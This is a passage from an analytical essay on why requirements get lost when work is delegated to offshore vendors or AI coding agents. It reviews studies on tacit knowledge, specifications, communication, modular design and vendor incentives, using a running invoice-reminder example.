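She might catch the bank fee if she thought hard about edge cases. Otherwise, her phrase "any of it is unpaid" is precise but wrong, and a receiver who follows it will send a reminder for £10. She may not think to explain the branches, because her office has never needed to define "customer". The unmatched payments are the least likely to occur to her, because she thinks of them as part of the clerk's morning work and not as a rule about reminders. This is tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down and sometimes cannot put into words when asked. None of the template's headings would prompt her for it, and a longer template helps only if somebody already knows what heading to add.

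The experiment shows signs of this limit, since programs from the long-template group still failed 51 per cent of the hidden tests for omitted constraints, compared with 76 per cent without a specification. Forgetfulness does not explain all of these failures, because some participants put little of their specification into their prompts. The participants also had to guess at rules that the researchers had chosen. The head of accounts has the opposite difficulty, because she is so familiar with her own rules that she does not notice them.

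One reply is to have someone look for faults in the draft. An essay published by O'Reilly suggests asking a second agent to find contradictions, missing failure cases, and ways to meet the written criteria while defeating their purpose. The second agent knows no more about the clerk's list than the first, but it could well ask what counts as paid, and the head of accounts might then remember the list. In that case, her answer to a question would supply the missing requirement. *SWE-Clar* (2026) measures how far questions can make up for incomplete requirements.

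### The cost of a long document

Each rule she adds takes time to write, and somebody has to read it. One team quoted by Agarwal and colleagues found that specification-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) as direct prompting and took about twice as long. Most interviewees who used these tools but had not built one read specifications only in part or had another agent review them. Similarly, a client's signature on an offshore specification records agreement even if the client only skimmed it.

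Specifications also go out of date. In 266 active repositories, 81.5 per cent of specification files had only one recorded commit. That figure overstates the neglect, because moving a file erases its earlier history and some tools create a new file for each change. But several interviewees described code changing while the specification stayed as it was.

It is less certain that length itself makes agents perform worse. The O'Reilly essay cites work by the company Chroma in which models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Common advice is to keep a CLAUDE.md file under about 300 lines, but *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that no controlled comparison had tested this limit. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length.

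How a document reached its present form may matter more than its length. *SpecPath* (2026) gave agents the same tested requirements, either directly or through various histories of revision. The average failure rates were almost identical, but in more than a third of the cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the revision histories. Some of this is chance, since agents vary from run to run on identical input. It is still a reason to replace the five-day rule rather than leave it in the file with a correction further down.

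### Tests as specifications

An acceptance test can serve as part of the specification if someone writes it before the code. For the reminder, it might read: given a customer with two overdue invoices, one of them disputed, when the morning check runs, then the customer gets one email listing only the undisputed invoice. The test can be read only one way, and the agent can run it itself. Removing examples in this form made Smékal's agent take about 7 per cent more steps, and removing any other single part of the specification did not measurably increase the number of steps. Removing the success criteria, which described the same behaviour in general terms, had no measurable effect.

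Onagh and Nayebi found that specifications with acceptance criteria were associated with worse results, which looks like a contradiction. They suspect that the criteria appeared more often in harder specifications. A simpler reason may be that their short template had a heading for acceptance criteria and the long one, as printed, did not, so the comparison may only reflect the difference between the two templates.

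A test defines the correct behavior exactly, but only for the case it covers. All the participants in that experiment wrote at least five tests and confirmed that their programs passed them, yet the programs still failed between a third and two-thirds of the hidden tests on average. Agarwal and colleagues report that agents now write most of the tests in specification-driven projects, and warn that one misunderstanding can then spread to all three of the specification, the code and the tests.

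Human review against a specification has a similar limit. In the InfoQ article's experiment, five reviewers looked for defects in generated banking software, with and without the approved specification. They found about half the defects either way. With the specification, they could tie 81 per cent of their findings to a particular requirement, but the review took 48 minutes instead of 27. Tying findings to requirements would help a client in a dispute with a vendor over what the contract covered, but it would not help with the unmatched payments, which are in neither the document nor the tests.

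The reminders the accounts department has already sent are one record of its unwritten rules. If the head of accounts ran the new software on last month's invoices and compared its list with the department's own, she would see at once that they differed on the builders' merchants and the largest customer, even though she had never thought to write a rule about either.

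## The view that understanding has to be built through exchange

On this view, a client cannot finish working out what it wants and then send a specification to a vendor. The two sides have to discuss the specification, explaining, asking and correcting each other until they mean the same thing. For example, a developer who spent one morning beside the clerk in the accounts department would see the list of unmatched payments, ask what it was for, and learn a rule that no template had prompted the head of accounts to write down.

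### What programmers know beyond the documents

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

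A programmer with a theory of the billing system could explain which part of the department's work each piece of code handles and why the code is written that way. When the department wanted a new feature, the programmer could see which existing feature it resembled and so where it belonged. Naur thought documents could never fully convey this last ability, because people cannot reduce such similarities to rules, just as they cannot reduce the similarities between faces or tunes to rules.

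His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written one that worked well, and group B had to adapt it to a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length and would have spoiled the compiler's simple structure. Members of group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

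This case is awkward for people who favour fuller specifications, because the documents already contained the information. Group B needed somebody to review its proposals and point out what it had missed. However, Naur had only a few such cases, from his own experience or from people directly involved, so they don't show how often good documentation fails. The compiler case also concerns program design rather than what a client wanted. Naur's argument covers both, since he thought programmers had to understand the activity a program supports before they could judge which parts of that activity mattered.

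### Not knowing what the other side knows

Common ground is what both parties know and know that the other knows. *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration* (Cramton, 2001) describes three ways to establish it. People can share an experience, tell each other things, or assume what someone knows from the group they belong to, such as that a cab driver knows the way to the airport. Distant colleagues share few experiences, so they depend more on messages and assumptions.

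Cramton studied 13 teams of graduate students, each with two members at each of three universities. Two of the universities were in the United States and the third was in Canada, Australia or Portugal. The teams had seven weeks to plan an internet business. She analysed 1,649 emails, records of online chats, and papers in which 26 of the students examined what had happened in their teams. She identified five kinds of failure by working out what each person had received.

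| Failure | Example | Teams with the problem | Teams where it was serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| People did not pass on or remember facts about their own situation | One university graded students on using chat tools. Partners elsewhere didn't know this and refused to schedule a chat. | 10 | 7 |
| Some members lacked information that others had | A student sent six emails to a list that left out one teammate, then thought the teammate was ignoring his work. | 12 | 9 |
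| Writer and reader disagreed about what was important | A student asked for a change in a postscript to a long email. The reader later insisted he had never heard of it. | 9 | 3 |
| Some members got information faster than others | Some could read email at any hour and others only at their university. | 8 | 3 |
| People misread silence | A student asked if she needed to submit anything before going away, and took the lack of a reply to mean no. | 13 | 6 |

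Each side could misread the other's silence. In one team, a Portuguese student suggested a business idea. The Americans found it creative but too complex, and discussed it by email without copying her. The team then voted for another idea, so it looked to her as if nobody had responded to hers. When the Portuguese members went quiet after the vote, the Americans took this as consent. The Portuguese eventually explained that they were waiting for instructions because the others "had decided everything".

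Students tended to blame such problems on a teammate's character, since they could not see the teammate's circumstances. They often kept the bad impression even after learning the facts. Hostile factions formed in seven of the 13 teams.

Cramton's teams were students writing business plans, and they could not travel or use video calls. She had no teams working in one place to compare them with. More importantly for this view, she found no clear relationship between a team's information problems and its grades. Frequent, friendly contact evidently doesn't guarantee good work. One team exchanged only 65 emails and averaged over 90 per cent, while the team that exchanged the most, 217, got on best and averaged 86. Some of its members thought their desire for harmony had kept them from criticising each other's ideas.

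### Giving, demanding and breaking sense

Vlaar, van Fenema and Tiwari (2008), in *Cocreating Understanding and Value in Distributed Work*, distinguish three things people do in such exchanges. They studied a project at one of India's largest offshore vendors, where part of the vendor's team worked onsite and part offshore. The billing system can illustrate all three:

- *Sensegiving* is offering an explanation. The vendor's onsite analyst tells the developers that a customer with several late invoices gets one reminder because separate emails annoyed people.
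- *Sensedemanding* is asking for an explanation. A developer asks what the department does with a payment that arrives without an invoice number.
- *Sensebreaking* is upsetting an understanding that someone already has. A developer points out that, under the written rule, a customer whose bank deducted £10 will get a reminder, and the head of accounts realises that "unpaid" is not what she meant.

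Vlaar and colleagues propose that people do these three things when their knowledge and experience differ, or when requirements are complex, unstable, ambiguous or new. All three make people more likely to reach a shared understanding they can act on. Sensebreaking is especially useful for reaching an understanding that neither side had at the start, as with the bank fee. This theory comes from one case, and researchers still need to test whether teams that do more of these things lose fewer requirements.

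A British software company with a subsidiary in Bangladesh had trouble with the first two. For *Knowledge Management in Globally Distributed Software Development Teams*, Aman and Nicholson (2012) interviewed 18 people there and followed several projects over two years. Staff in the UK met the clients and wrote the specifications, and the team in Bangladesh wrote the code without dealing with the UK clients. An offshore project manager recalled the instruction as "we don't have to know about the client", so long as the team understood the specification. This is almost pure knowledge substitution, and at first it worked badly. The developers guessed wrong about the clients' business, and the UK office had to send work back.

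The UK staff described the requirements in as much detail as they could and sent links to clients' websites. The developers asked mostly about clients and requirements rather than technical matters. But they often did not ask at all, some struggled with English, and they had too little experience of businesses like the clients' to make full use of the answers.

### Two projects between the same companies

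*Distributed Communication as Collective Socio-material Sensemaking in Global Software Work* (Vidolov and Kelly, 2009) comes closer to testing the view, because it compares two consecutive projects. The client was a start-up in Cork, Ireland, that sold technology for recovering lost or stolen devices. Its vendor had an office in Dublin and developers in Jaipur, India. The researchers interviewed the people involved and analysed more than 500 emails. Both companies regarded the first project as a success, but the second ended in a commercial dispute.

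At the start of the first project, the client sent the vendor its documents, and its technical staff took the vendor's project manager through the system. The two sides held four conference calls in the first week. They raised questions by email, settled them on a call, and sent everyone minutes of what they had agreed. The calls became less frequent once the vendor had drawn up a plan, but the two project managers still talked on Skype at least once a week.

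The same developers in Jaipur worked on the second project, and by then they knew the system. The client's project manager had moved on to other work, and a senior developer had become the main contact. This developer and the vendor's manager mostly exchanged long emails, and a reply could take a day or more. The vendor's manager assumed the documents were complete, and later said his team might have started coding before it properly understood them. The client's former project manager had seen the same documents as a starting point. He recalled one item in the documentation that the vendor did not build at first because nobody had specifically talked about it.

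| | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| Documents exchanged | 38 | 13 |
| Conference calls | 9 | 2 |
| Sets of minutes exchanged | 9 | 3 |

The first project was slightly longer, but not enough to explain these differences. It is less certain that the lack of exchange caused the failure. The client had a new contact and, as its former manager later admitted, no real project manager. The companies were quarrelling about money, and the vendor's manager had exaggerated his team's progress. The failure also caused some of the silence, because the former manager had by then told his developer to forget about the vendor.

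People on both sides blamed poor communication, which is easy to agree on because it does not settle who was at fault. In the cancelled Dutch project, the contractor's explanation also sounded plausible until researchers checked it against the test reports.

The counts do not show that talking works better than writing, either. The successful project had almost three times as many documents as the second project, and the vendor's manager said that the second project's specifications were not exhaustive. Vidolov and Kelly conclude that talking and writing work together: people discuss a document, settle what it means, write that down, and then discuss the new version.

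The second project also started after the two sides had worked together for several months, but it still failed. According to the vendor's chief executive, both sides assumed that communication was working because it had worked before. A good history may therefore make people check less, even though they can learn little from it about new requirements.

### Visits, onsite staff, restating and storyboards

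People who accept this view recommend several practices, but the evidence for each is fairly thin. In *Navigating the mutual knowledge problem*, Koppman and Gupta (2014) studied two matched product development teams over ten months and described how workers overcame a lack of common ground through practices that emerged as they worked.

On a visit, a developer watches people do the job the software will support, asks about anything unfamiliar, and compares the answers with the specification before going home. Visits are the most direct way to find tacit knowledge, because nobody has to think of mentioning it. The New Zealand team leaders in Damian and Zowghi's study had visited their company's main site and worked well with the developers there, but they had also known the system for years. The Irish client and its vendor completed their first project successfully without any visit to discuss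 requirements; they met in person only twice, both times about commercial matters. When their second project was failing, the client's former manager was too busy to go to India or send anyone. He said afterwards that if the vendor had admitted its confusion, he would have spent a day on the phone with its manager or flown him over.

A vendor can instead keep some of its staff at the client's office. They ask the client questions in person, explain the answers to the offshore team, and bring back that team's questions. Eight to Late's *Relational factors in managing outsourced projects* (2010) describes a study in which Peter Haried and K. Ramamurthy interviewed people at five US clients and six Indian vendors about eight projects. The clients found an onsite team effective, and it relieved them of communicating with the offshore team. All the vendors called it critical. The study collected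 opinions about the relationship and did not measure the software. The researchers also reached the vendors through their clients, which may have favoured relationships that were going well. Onsite staff also add a handoff between the client and the developers. The British company's UK staff understood its clients, but their colleagues in Bangladesh still built the wrong thing.

Restating takes less effort. The receiver reads the specification, writes its own account of what the software will do in particular situations, and sends it back. The delegator corrects the account, and the receiver revises it until they agree. For the reminders, a developer might write: "A builders' merchant has late invoices at three branches. The program emails each branch its own list." The head of accounts would see immediately that this was wrong, though she had never thought to define "customer".

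In the successful Irish project, the vendor responded to the client's specifications with a project plan and a set of use cases, which describe how someone uses the software to get something done. The client's manager called the use cases "a critical document", and they prompted more discussion than any other document. People on the project also talked a great deal, so the separate effect of the use cases is unknown. Merely rewording the specification would probably achieve little.

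A storyboard does something similar with pictures. The analyst sketches each screen in order, notes what the user does there and why, and goes through the sequence with the client and the developers. One developer in Bangladesh complained that his specification had "no picture but just text", so he had to imagine the screens, the users and their business. The company later added a walkthrough of the functions and a more detailed technical specification. Developers said they could then visualise a project from the client's point of view, and the UK office gradually had to return less code. Aman and Nicholson do not attribute the improvement to the documents alone, because the team had also begun to serve clients in Bangladesh and most of its developers had by then worked there for over five years.

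### The price of talking

Exchange takes time from the people who know the business best, and they usually have other work. A director at the British company said her staff spent "quite a lot of time explaining things" to developers, and they would have to start again whenever one of those developers left.

Conversation also leaves no record unless somebody makes one. At the vendor in Pakistan that Hussain and colleagues studied, managers and developers settled changes by talking, and testers who didn't know about the changes reported correct software as faulty. Cramton calls this unevenly distributed information. Minutes help, but a person who missed the call can misread them like any other document.

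The outcomes in these studies are also weak evidence about requirements loss. Cramton used grades, Vidolov and Kelly used the two companies' opinions of their projects, and Haried and Ramamurthy used interviews about trust and commitment. Like the field studies of lost requirements, none had an independent record of what the client meant. The case for exchange therefore rests mainly on detailed accounts of how particular misunderstandings arose. Those accounts are convincing about the mechanism, but they cannot show whether a client should spend an extra hour on a call or on the specification.

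### When a session starts with only its files

An AI agent starts a new session with code and documents but no memory of earlier conversations, and a new programming team can be in the same position. Naur said that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if it still runs. He called this understanding the program's theory. He thought that recovering it from documentation alone was "strictly impossible" and that newcomers had to work closely with people who already had it.

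Naur accepted that programmers can make a change in many different ways that all work, but said that only someone with the theory can tell which of them fit the program's design. Group B's additions might well have passed every test. His claim is therefore compatible with Smékal's experiment, in which an agent fixed bugs just as reliably from a bare user story as from a full specification. A high pass rate shows that agents can often work out what a program should do, but not that they keep its structure sound for the next ten years.

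Within a session, exchange with an agent is easier than with a distant vendor, because an answer takes seconds or minutes. The user and the agent can still have different information without realising it. If the head of accounts mentions disputed invoices early on and a later summary omits them, she will still think the agent has this information. The student who left a teammate off his mailing list made the same kind of mistake.

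People who have no shared history with a partner also rely on assumptions about that type of partner. The professionals Petridis and colleagues (2026) studied gave an AI step-by-step instructions because they expected it to take requests literally. This is common ground by category, like assuming that a cab driver knows the airport, and the assumption may be wrong for a particular model. Some of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed in 2026 had a better experience. While drafting a specification with an agent, they discovered what they had not yet decided. This resembles sensebreaking, but the new understanding was the person's, and the agent would not have it in its next session unless somebody saved it.

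A project file is the usual substitute for a shared history. It keeps the conclusions of earlier exchanges, but often not the reasons or examples that led to them. For instance, the instruction "Check unmatched payments before sending reminders" would be more useful if the file also included the reason, which is that customers often leave out the invoice number. An agent could then apply that reason to a case the rule does not mention, such as a payment with the wrong invoice number.

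Restating is probably the easiest practice for users to adopt. Before writing any code, an agent can describe what it is about to build in terms of particular customers and invoices, and the head of accounts can correct the description. She can ask for this at the start of every session, which few clients could ask of a vendor. The agent can also look at last month's payments and reminders in place of a visit, though these won't show anything the clerk does without leaving a record.

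None of this gives anyone a theory of the finished program. The head of accounts does not read code, and the agent's session is over. With a vendor, she could at least have phoned the developer to ask why the software treats part-paid invoices as it does. She can ask a new session, which will work out an answer from the files, but Naur warned that a theory rebuilt this way may differ from the original programmers'.

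## The view that work should be divided so that less needs explaining

A fuller specification or a longer conversation gives the receiver more of what the client knows. The client can also divide the work so that the receiver needs to know less. If a vendor's part of the program never deals with payments, the head of accounts does not have to explain the list of unmatched payments to that vendor.

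### Hiding what is likely to change

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how to split a program into modules, parts that different people can build separately. The usual method was to make each step of the program a module. For the reminders, one developer would build the step that finds the late invoices, another the step that groups them by customer, and a third the step that writes the emails. All three would have to know what the accounts department means by "invoice", "customer" and "paid", and a change in any of these meanings could affect all their work.

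Parnas advised starting from a list of the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and hiding each one inside a single module. The wholesaler's staff could build a module that selects who gets a reminder and produces a list every morning of email addresses and the invoices to mention in each email. The vendor would build the module that sends the emails. Its developer would not need to know about disputed invoices, bank fees or the eleven branches, and would have nothing to change when the company moved from five days to ten. The agreed form of the list is an interface, which describes what one module gives another. If the interface stays the same, the staff and the vendor have little to discuss.

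Dividing the work this way does not uncover any of the department's unwritten rules. Somebody still has to find out about the unmatched payments, but that person now works in the same building as the clerk. The company also saves less money, because it outsources only the easy part of the work.

Melvin Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that the structure of a system mirrors the structure of the organisation that designed it. Together, the two arguments suggest giving each site a part of the system that depends little on the other site's part, since people at different sites will talk less anyway. Conway also warned, though later readers mostly overlooked it, that who needs to talk to whom depends on the current design, so a company that assigns work according to its first design may later find that it has separated people who need to talk to each other.

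### Interfaces that failed when the parts met

Lucent Technologies divided a telecommunications product in this way between an established site in Germany and a new one in Britain. Only one site worked on each component. In *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, Herbsleb and Grinter (1999) studied integration, the stage when developers assembled the components into a working product. They held ten interviews with managers and technical leads, who said integration was a trouble spot, and then eight more about integration.

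The project had a 40-step integration plan, but the developers soon stopped following it closely. Components were not ready on the planned dates, and developers said the plan changed every week. The product also had to run on hardware and software from other Lucent divisions and other companies, and the planners had underestimated the work of assembling them.

The interface documents showed the order in which components exchanged messages, but often left out the type of a message, what it should return, or how fast a component had to respond. Each team wrote simulators of the other components so it could test its own before the others existed. A team that had misunderstood another component built the same misunderstanding into its simulator, so its tests passed. The mismatch appeared only when the real components were connected.

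The same thing could easily happen with the reminders. Suppose the company's module gives amounts in pence, but the vendor's developer assumes pounds and makes up a test list in pounds. Both sides' tests would pass, and the first real customer would get a demand for a hundred times what it owes.

The Lucent developers did foresee many of these conflicts. They contacted whoever was responsible for the other component and agreed on a more exact version of the interface. Herbsleb and Grinter doubt that better documents at the start would have made these agreements unnecessary, because the developers often learned what to specify by doing the design work. But the developers seldom recorded what they agreed. In one case, a developer had arranged for another component to check all the data it sent to his. The testers did not know this, so they sent his component bad data and reported a series of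 bugs. The testers in Pakistan whom Hussain and colleagues studied also filed mistaken bug reports, for much the same reason.

Developers found other conflicts only by chance. Two colleagues at one site discovered in casual conversation that they had contradictory ideas about which circuit board would carry a certain chip, and settled it in minutes. Neither had known there was anything to ask. Developers at different sites had few such conversations, so a conflict like this was likely to last until integration.

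Keeping the sites apart also created problems. Each site developed its own system for recording changes and building the software, and eventually a version that worked at one site would not compile at the other. At first, almost everyone on the board that approved changes came from one site. They did not understand the other site's code and approved changes that caused trouble in it, until an architect from that site joined the board.

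Herbsleb and Grinter still recommend dividing work along the clearest boundaries in the design, but only for products, or parts of products, that the company understands well and whose interfaces are likely to stay stable. This condition makes their recommendation much narrower than the original argument, because a new product rarely has stable interfaces. They also advise sending people to the other site early in the project, so that some of them know whom to ask later. Their evidence comes from one project, in the phase its staff had found hardest, and they had no single-site project to compare it with. It also concerns what the teams needed to know about each other's components, and only indirectly what a customer wanted.

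### Components shared between sites at Microsoft

Windows Vista had a much better outcome, even though some of its components had developers on different continents. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) examined more than 3,000 Vista binaries, the files of machine code that make up the operating system. Several thousand Microsoft developers in Asia, Europe and North America had worked on them. The researchers classified each binary by the smallest area, such as a building, campus or continent, where developers made at least 75 per cent of the recorded changes to its code, and counted its failures in the six months after release.

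Distributed binaries had 9.2 per cent more failures on average than binaries built in one place. Adjusting for the number of developers reduced the difference to 4.6 per cent, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Team size predicted failures far better than distance did. The adjustment could hide part of the effect if splitting a binary between sites means more people work on it, but even the unadjusted difference is small. The distributed binaries were not noticeably simpler, so managers do not seem to have kept the difference small by sending only easy work away.

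This is not strong evidence for careful division, because the binaries that people in different places worked on jointly hardly failed more often than the others. Anyone following Parnas and Conway would try to avoid such joint work. Most of the work did stay together, though, with 68 per cent of binaries getting at least three-quarters of their changes from one building.

Bird and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each piece of code had one clear owner from design to maintenance. All the sites had used the same tools for years. Developers combined their code gradually, so problems surfaced early. Experienced engineers, most of them originally from India, moved from the American headquarters to the site in Hyderabad and helped the two sides understand each other. Lucent's two sites had no such history and used separate systems. The researchers did not test whether any of these practices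 caused the result.

The study covers a single company that outsourced none of the work, and Bird and colleagues see no reason to expect the same result from an outsourced project. It also measures failures after release, meaning that a component did not perform its required functions. A feature that worked as specified but was not what the person who asked for it had meant would not necessarily count as a failure, so the study provides little evidence about requirements loss.

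### When the parts will not separate

Offshore vendors try to divide their work too. Srikanth and Puranam (2014), in *The Firm as a Coordination System*, interviewed 32 project managers at an American and an Indian vendor about 60 projects. The managers had made some effort to divide the code into modules in every project, but this was rarely enough, because requirements changed, parts depended on each other in unexpected ways, and the peculiarities of old systems prevented a clean split. Modules worked in three projects where staff from different companies shared an office, but this owed little to design, since the separate vendors were doing jobs that had little to do with each other in the first place.

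The researchers counted how many projects relied substantially on each method of coordination. A project could rely on more than one.

| Who worked on the project and where | Projects | Modules | Face-to-face contact | Tacit coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, one place | 8 | 0% | 100% | 12.5% |
| One firm, several places | 22 | 14% | 18% | 82% |
| Several firms, one place | 10 | 30% | 100% | 0% |
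| Several firms, several places | 20 | 35% | 95% | 5% |

Tacit coordination means fitting one's work to other people's without discussing it. For example, two offices of a vendor might follow the same coding procedures and keep their code in a shared repository where each can see the other's latest changes. A developer in one office can then predict what the other office will do. This relies on common ground, which people can build by watching each other's work as well as by talking.

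Separate companies usually lacked the shared procedures and tools, and had no common boss who could impose them. One project spent four months creating a joint method and training both companies' staff in it. Vendors usually kept some of their staff onsite, where they could use the vendor's procedures to coordinate with their colleagues offshore. Only one project between distant firms relied on tacit coordination, and its client had hired many former employees of the vendor.

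Srikanth and Puranam warn that their projects are not a representative sample, so the percentages do not describe the industry. All the managers worked for vendors. Their explanations of why modules failed are more useful than the counts, and they match what happened at Lucent.

Srikanth and Puranam (2011) give modules more credit in *Integrating distributed work*, a survey of 126 business service processes that companies had moved offshore. Processes that depended heavily on work kept at home tended to perform worse, but dividing the work into modules reduced this harm, as did communication and common ground. Srikanth and Puranam also suggest that companies invest too little in common ground. In London Business School's *Why coordination not knowledge transfer is the key to successful offshoring*, Puranam goes further and says that offshore work does not have to be simple or standardised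 if the people involved understand how their counterparts work, which they can learn from past projects together or from the same training.

### When moving the work costs more than expected

A clean division of work may also help when a company's plans go wrong. Larsen (2016), in *Failing to Estimate the Costs of Offshoring*, surveyed Danish and Swedish firms about 224 cases of moving an activity abroad. The move cost more than expected in 27.6 per cent of cases, about as much as expected in 60.3 per cent, and less in 12.1 per cent. Activities that cost more than expected to move tended to perform worse afterwards, by the firms' own ratings of quality, flexibility, productivity, profitability and cost.

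This link was weaker where the activity was modular and stronger where it needed frequent communication with the home office. Larsen argues that an unexpected cost is mainly a local problem, which an offshore unit with a self-contained job can handle by rearranging its own work. A unit that depends on constant contact with the home office has to negotiate with people there who may have other priorities.

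Where costs were close to expectations, activities with a lot of communication performed better than those with little, so it would be wrong to conclude that communication did harm. That advantage disappeared when costs overran, but the statistical evidence for this effect was weak once the analysis also accounted for modularity.

Larsen's scale for modularity also measured how far "procedures, manuals and blueprints" defined the interfaces, so a high score partly reflects good documentation. One person at each firm supplied both the cost estimate and the performance ratings, which also included cost. Only 15.3 per cent of the cases were research and development, the category that included software development. Most were production work such as assembly, where the parts may be much easier to separate.

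The evidence from research and development is less favourable. *Efficacy of R&D Work in Offshore Captive Centers* (Mani, Srikanth and Bharadwaj, 2014) surveyed 132 centres that foreign companies had set up in India and found that dividing work into modules across locations was largely ineffective for at least some R&D work. Modules seem to help most when people already understand the work well enough to know where to divide it, which is also when they could most easily have written a good specification.

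### Module boundaries for agents

Some developers now try to build large systems by assigning one AI agent to the screens, another to the server and another to the database, and adding software to coordinate them. Oren Eini argues in *The GPU Is the New Bangalore* that this is backwards. In his view, module boundaries and agreed interfaces already let specialised workers coordinate, and developers should reduce how much the parts need to communicate instead of building a better channel between them. He thinks this applies equally to employees, offshore teams and language models.

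Eini offers experience rather than measurements, but the argument is worth taking seriously because a job that requires less background leaves less for compaction to drop. An agent working in the company's own repository can also see the latest changes, which staff at separate firms often could not. However, the problem with Lucent's simulators could recur if an agent writes both a module and a stand-in for a neighboring module.

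The division also works only if the agent understands the code around its own part. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this on 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 open-source projects. For each task, it listed what a correct change required but the original request left unstated, an average of 4.5 requirements. One task was to stop an import tool from removing spaces in tab-separated files, and the unstated requirement was to leave its handling of comma-separated files unchanged.

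The researchers ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with six models each. The agents completed 31.5 per cent of the tasks on average, and the best combination completed 49.7 per cent. A separate model read the record of each run and judged which of the unstated points the agent had covered. All three agents did best on the intent and scope of the change and worse on matters closer to the code. Codex covered 42.0 per cent of the points about code structure and naming and 41.9 per cent of those about what the data meant. Claude Code's lowest score was 54.2 per cent, for code structure.

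Missed requirements were the most common cause of failure for most combinations of agent and model, accounting for 24.5 to 46.0 per cent of all runs. The agents were better at finding where to make changes. Claude Code identified 79.7 per cent of the locations that needed changing, but only 41.6 per cent of the constraints to respect and checks to carry out.

These results complicate Eini's advice but do not refute it. Zhou and colleagues did not compare well-divided code with badly divided code, so they cannot say whether better modules would have raised the scores. They also drew their lists partly from the developers' finished changes and discussions, so an agent may have been unable to discover some of the points beforehand. But people on either side of an interface have to agree on structure and the meaning of data, and agents often failed to work these out from the code.

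A small module therefore still needs some explanation, mostly about how it connects to the rest of the system. If the head of accounts' company gives an agent only the email module, the agent doesn't need the rule on disputed invoices, but it does need to know that amounts are in pence and exclude anything already paid, and that a "customer" is whoever pays the bill, even when eleven branches placed the orders.

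## The view that the receiver's incentives cause the loss

On this view, the vendor may not be trying very hard to build what the client meant, because it earns more by doing something else. A developer can notice that "five days after the due date" has two meanings and say nothing, since asking takes time and the answer might make the job bigger. The remedy is to change what the client pays for or to watch the vendor more closely, because better specifications, more discussion and cleaner module boundaries mainly help a vendor that is already trying.

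### Why a vendor might keep quiet

The argument comes from two branches of economics. One is agency theory, which studies cases where one party hires another whose interests differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully observe. Economists call the hired party the agent, whether or not it is an AI. Before the contract, a vendor knows better than its client how skilled its available staff are. Afterwards, it also knows better how much effort they are making and which doubts they have not shared with the client.

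Transaction cost economics tries to explain why companies buy some things and make others themselves. Oliver Williamson, who developed the theory, assumed that nobody can write a contract that covers everything and that some people will exploit the gaps. He called such behavior opportunism, or "self-interest seeking with guile". Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, explain why the theory predicts the most trouble where the work needs client-specific knowledge. If a developer spends a month learning how the wholesaler treats disputed invoices, the vendor cannot use that knowledge for any other client, so it is tempted to put too little into the project or to move the developer to another client's work without saying so. The client then has to spend more on checking.

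In the billing example, the vendor could staff the job with new graduates, stay silent about the ambiguous deadline, and later charge for the dispute rule as a change. By then its developers would know the billing system and the wholesaler could not easily hire anyone else, so the vendor could ask a high price.

Neither of the usual contracts removes the vendor's reason not to ask questions. A fixed-price contract makes the vendor absorb the cost of asking, while a time-and-materials contract pays it both to build the wrong thing and to correct it.

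Critics reply that a vendor that habitually cheats loses its reputation and repeat business. They also point out that a client would have to check even an honest vendor's work if the vendor did not understand the client's business. High spending on checks is therefore poor evidence of opportunism.

### What contracts and control change

*Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2003) studied 93 projects at a leading Indian vendor. A later erratum gives the sample as 55 fixed-price and 38 time-and-materials contracts. Uncertainty about the requirements, team size and a shortage of resources helped explain which contract a project had. The contract affected the vendor's profit, even after allowing for what the parties knew about the project when they chose the contract. *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects* reports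 that vendors earned more on average under time and materials, and uses data on 93 projects to examine whether they would therefore always prefer that contract.

These results show that the vendor stood to gain or lose money depending on the form of the contract, but not that this changed how it behaved, since profit can rise without anyone hiding a doubt or skimping on staff.

*The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* comes closer to showing how vendors behave. It uses data on 100 projects at a leading Indian vendor to argue that the vendor gave its better-trained people to fixed-price projects, where it bore most of the risk, and that this raised those projects' quality. Higher quality went with higher profit margins only under a fixed price. So a client who chooses a time-and-materials contract to keep the requirements flexible may get weaker staff. But quality, like the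 failure counts for Windows Vista, is not the same as fidelity to what the client meant.

Clients can also write supervision into the contract. *An Empirical Analysis of Contract Structures in IT Outsourcing* examined 112 contracts from 1993 to 2003 and sorted their provisions into four groups: monitoring, settling disputes, protecting property rights, and dealing with contingencies. A monitoring clause might give the head of accounts the right to see working software every two weeks, but it would help with the disputed invoices only if she tried one in the software.

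In *Control, Process Facilitation, and Requirements Change in Offshore Requirements Analysis*, Yadav, Adya and colleagues (2013) surveyed 115 professionals at 45 Indian providers to find out whether supervision helps while client and vendor work out the requirements. This stage tended to be less successful when requirements changed more, and more successful when the client's coordinators exercised more formal control. Control by the vendor's own coordinators had no similar effect. The client's coordinators also contributed by helping the two teams work together (process facilitation), but indirectly, by strengthening control.

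Vendor staff gave these answers, and people taking advantage of weak supervision would be unlikely to recommend more of it. The result can also be explained without opportunism. A client's coordinator, unlike most vendor coordinators, knows the client's business and can correct misunderstandings while checking the work. The survey measured respondents' opinions of success, and it cannot separate the effect of supervising people from the effect of giving them information.

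### Six projects at one German firm

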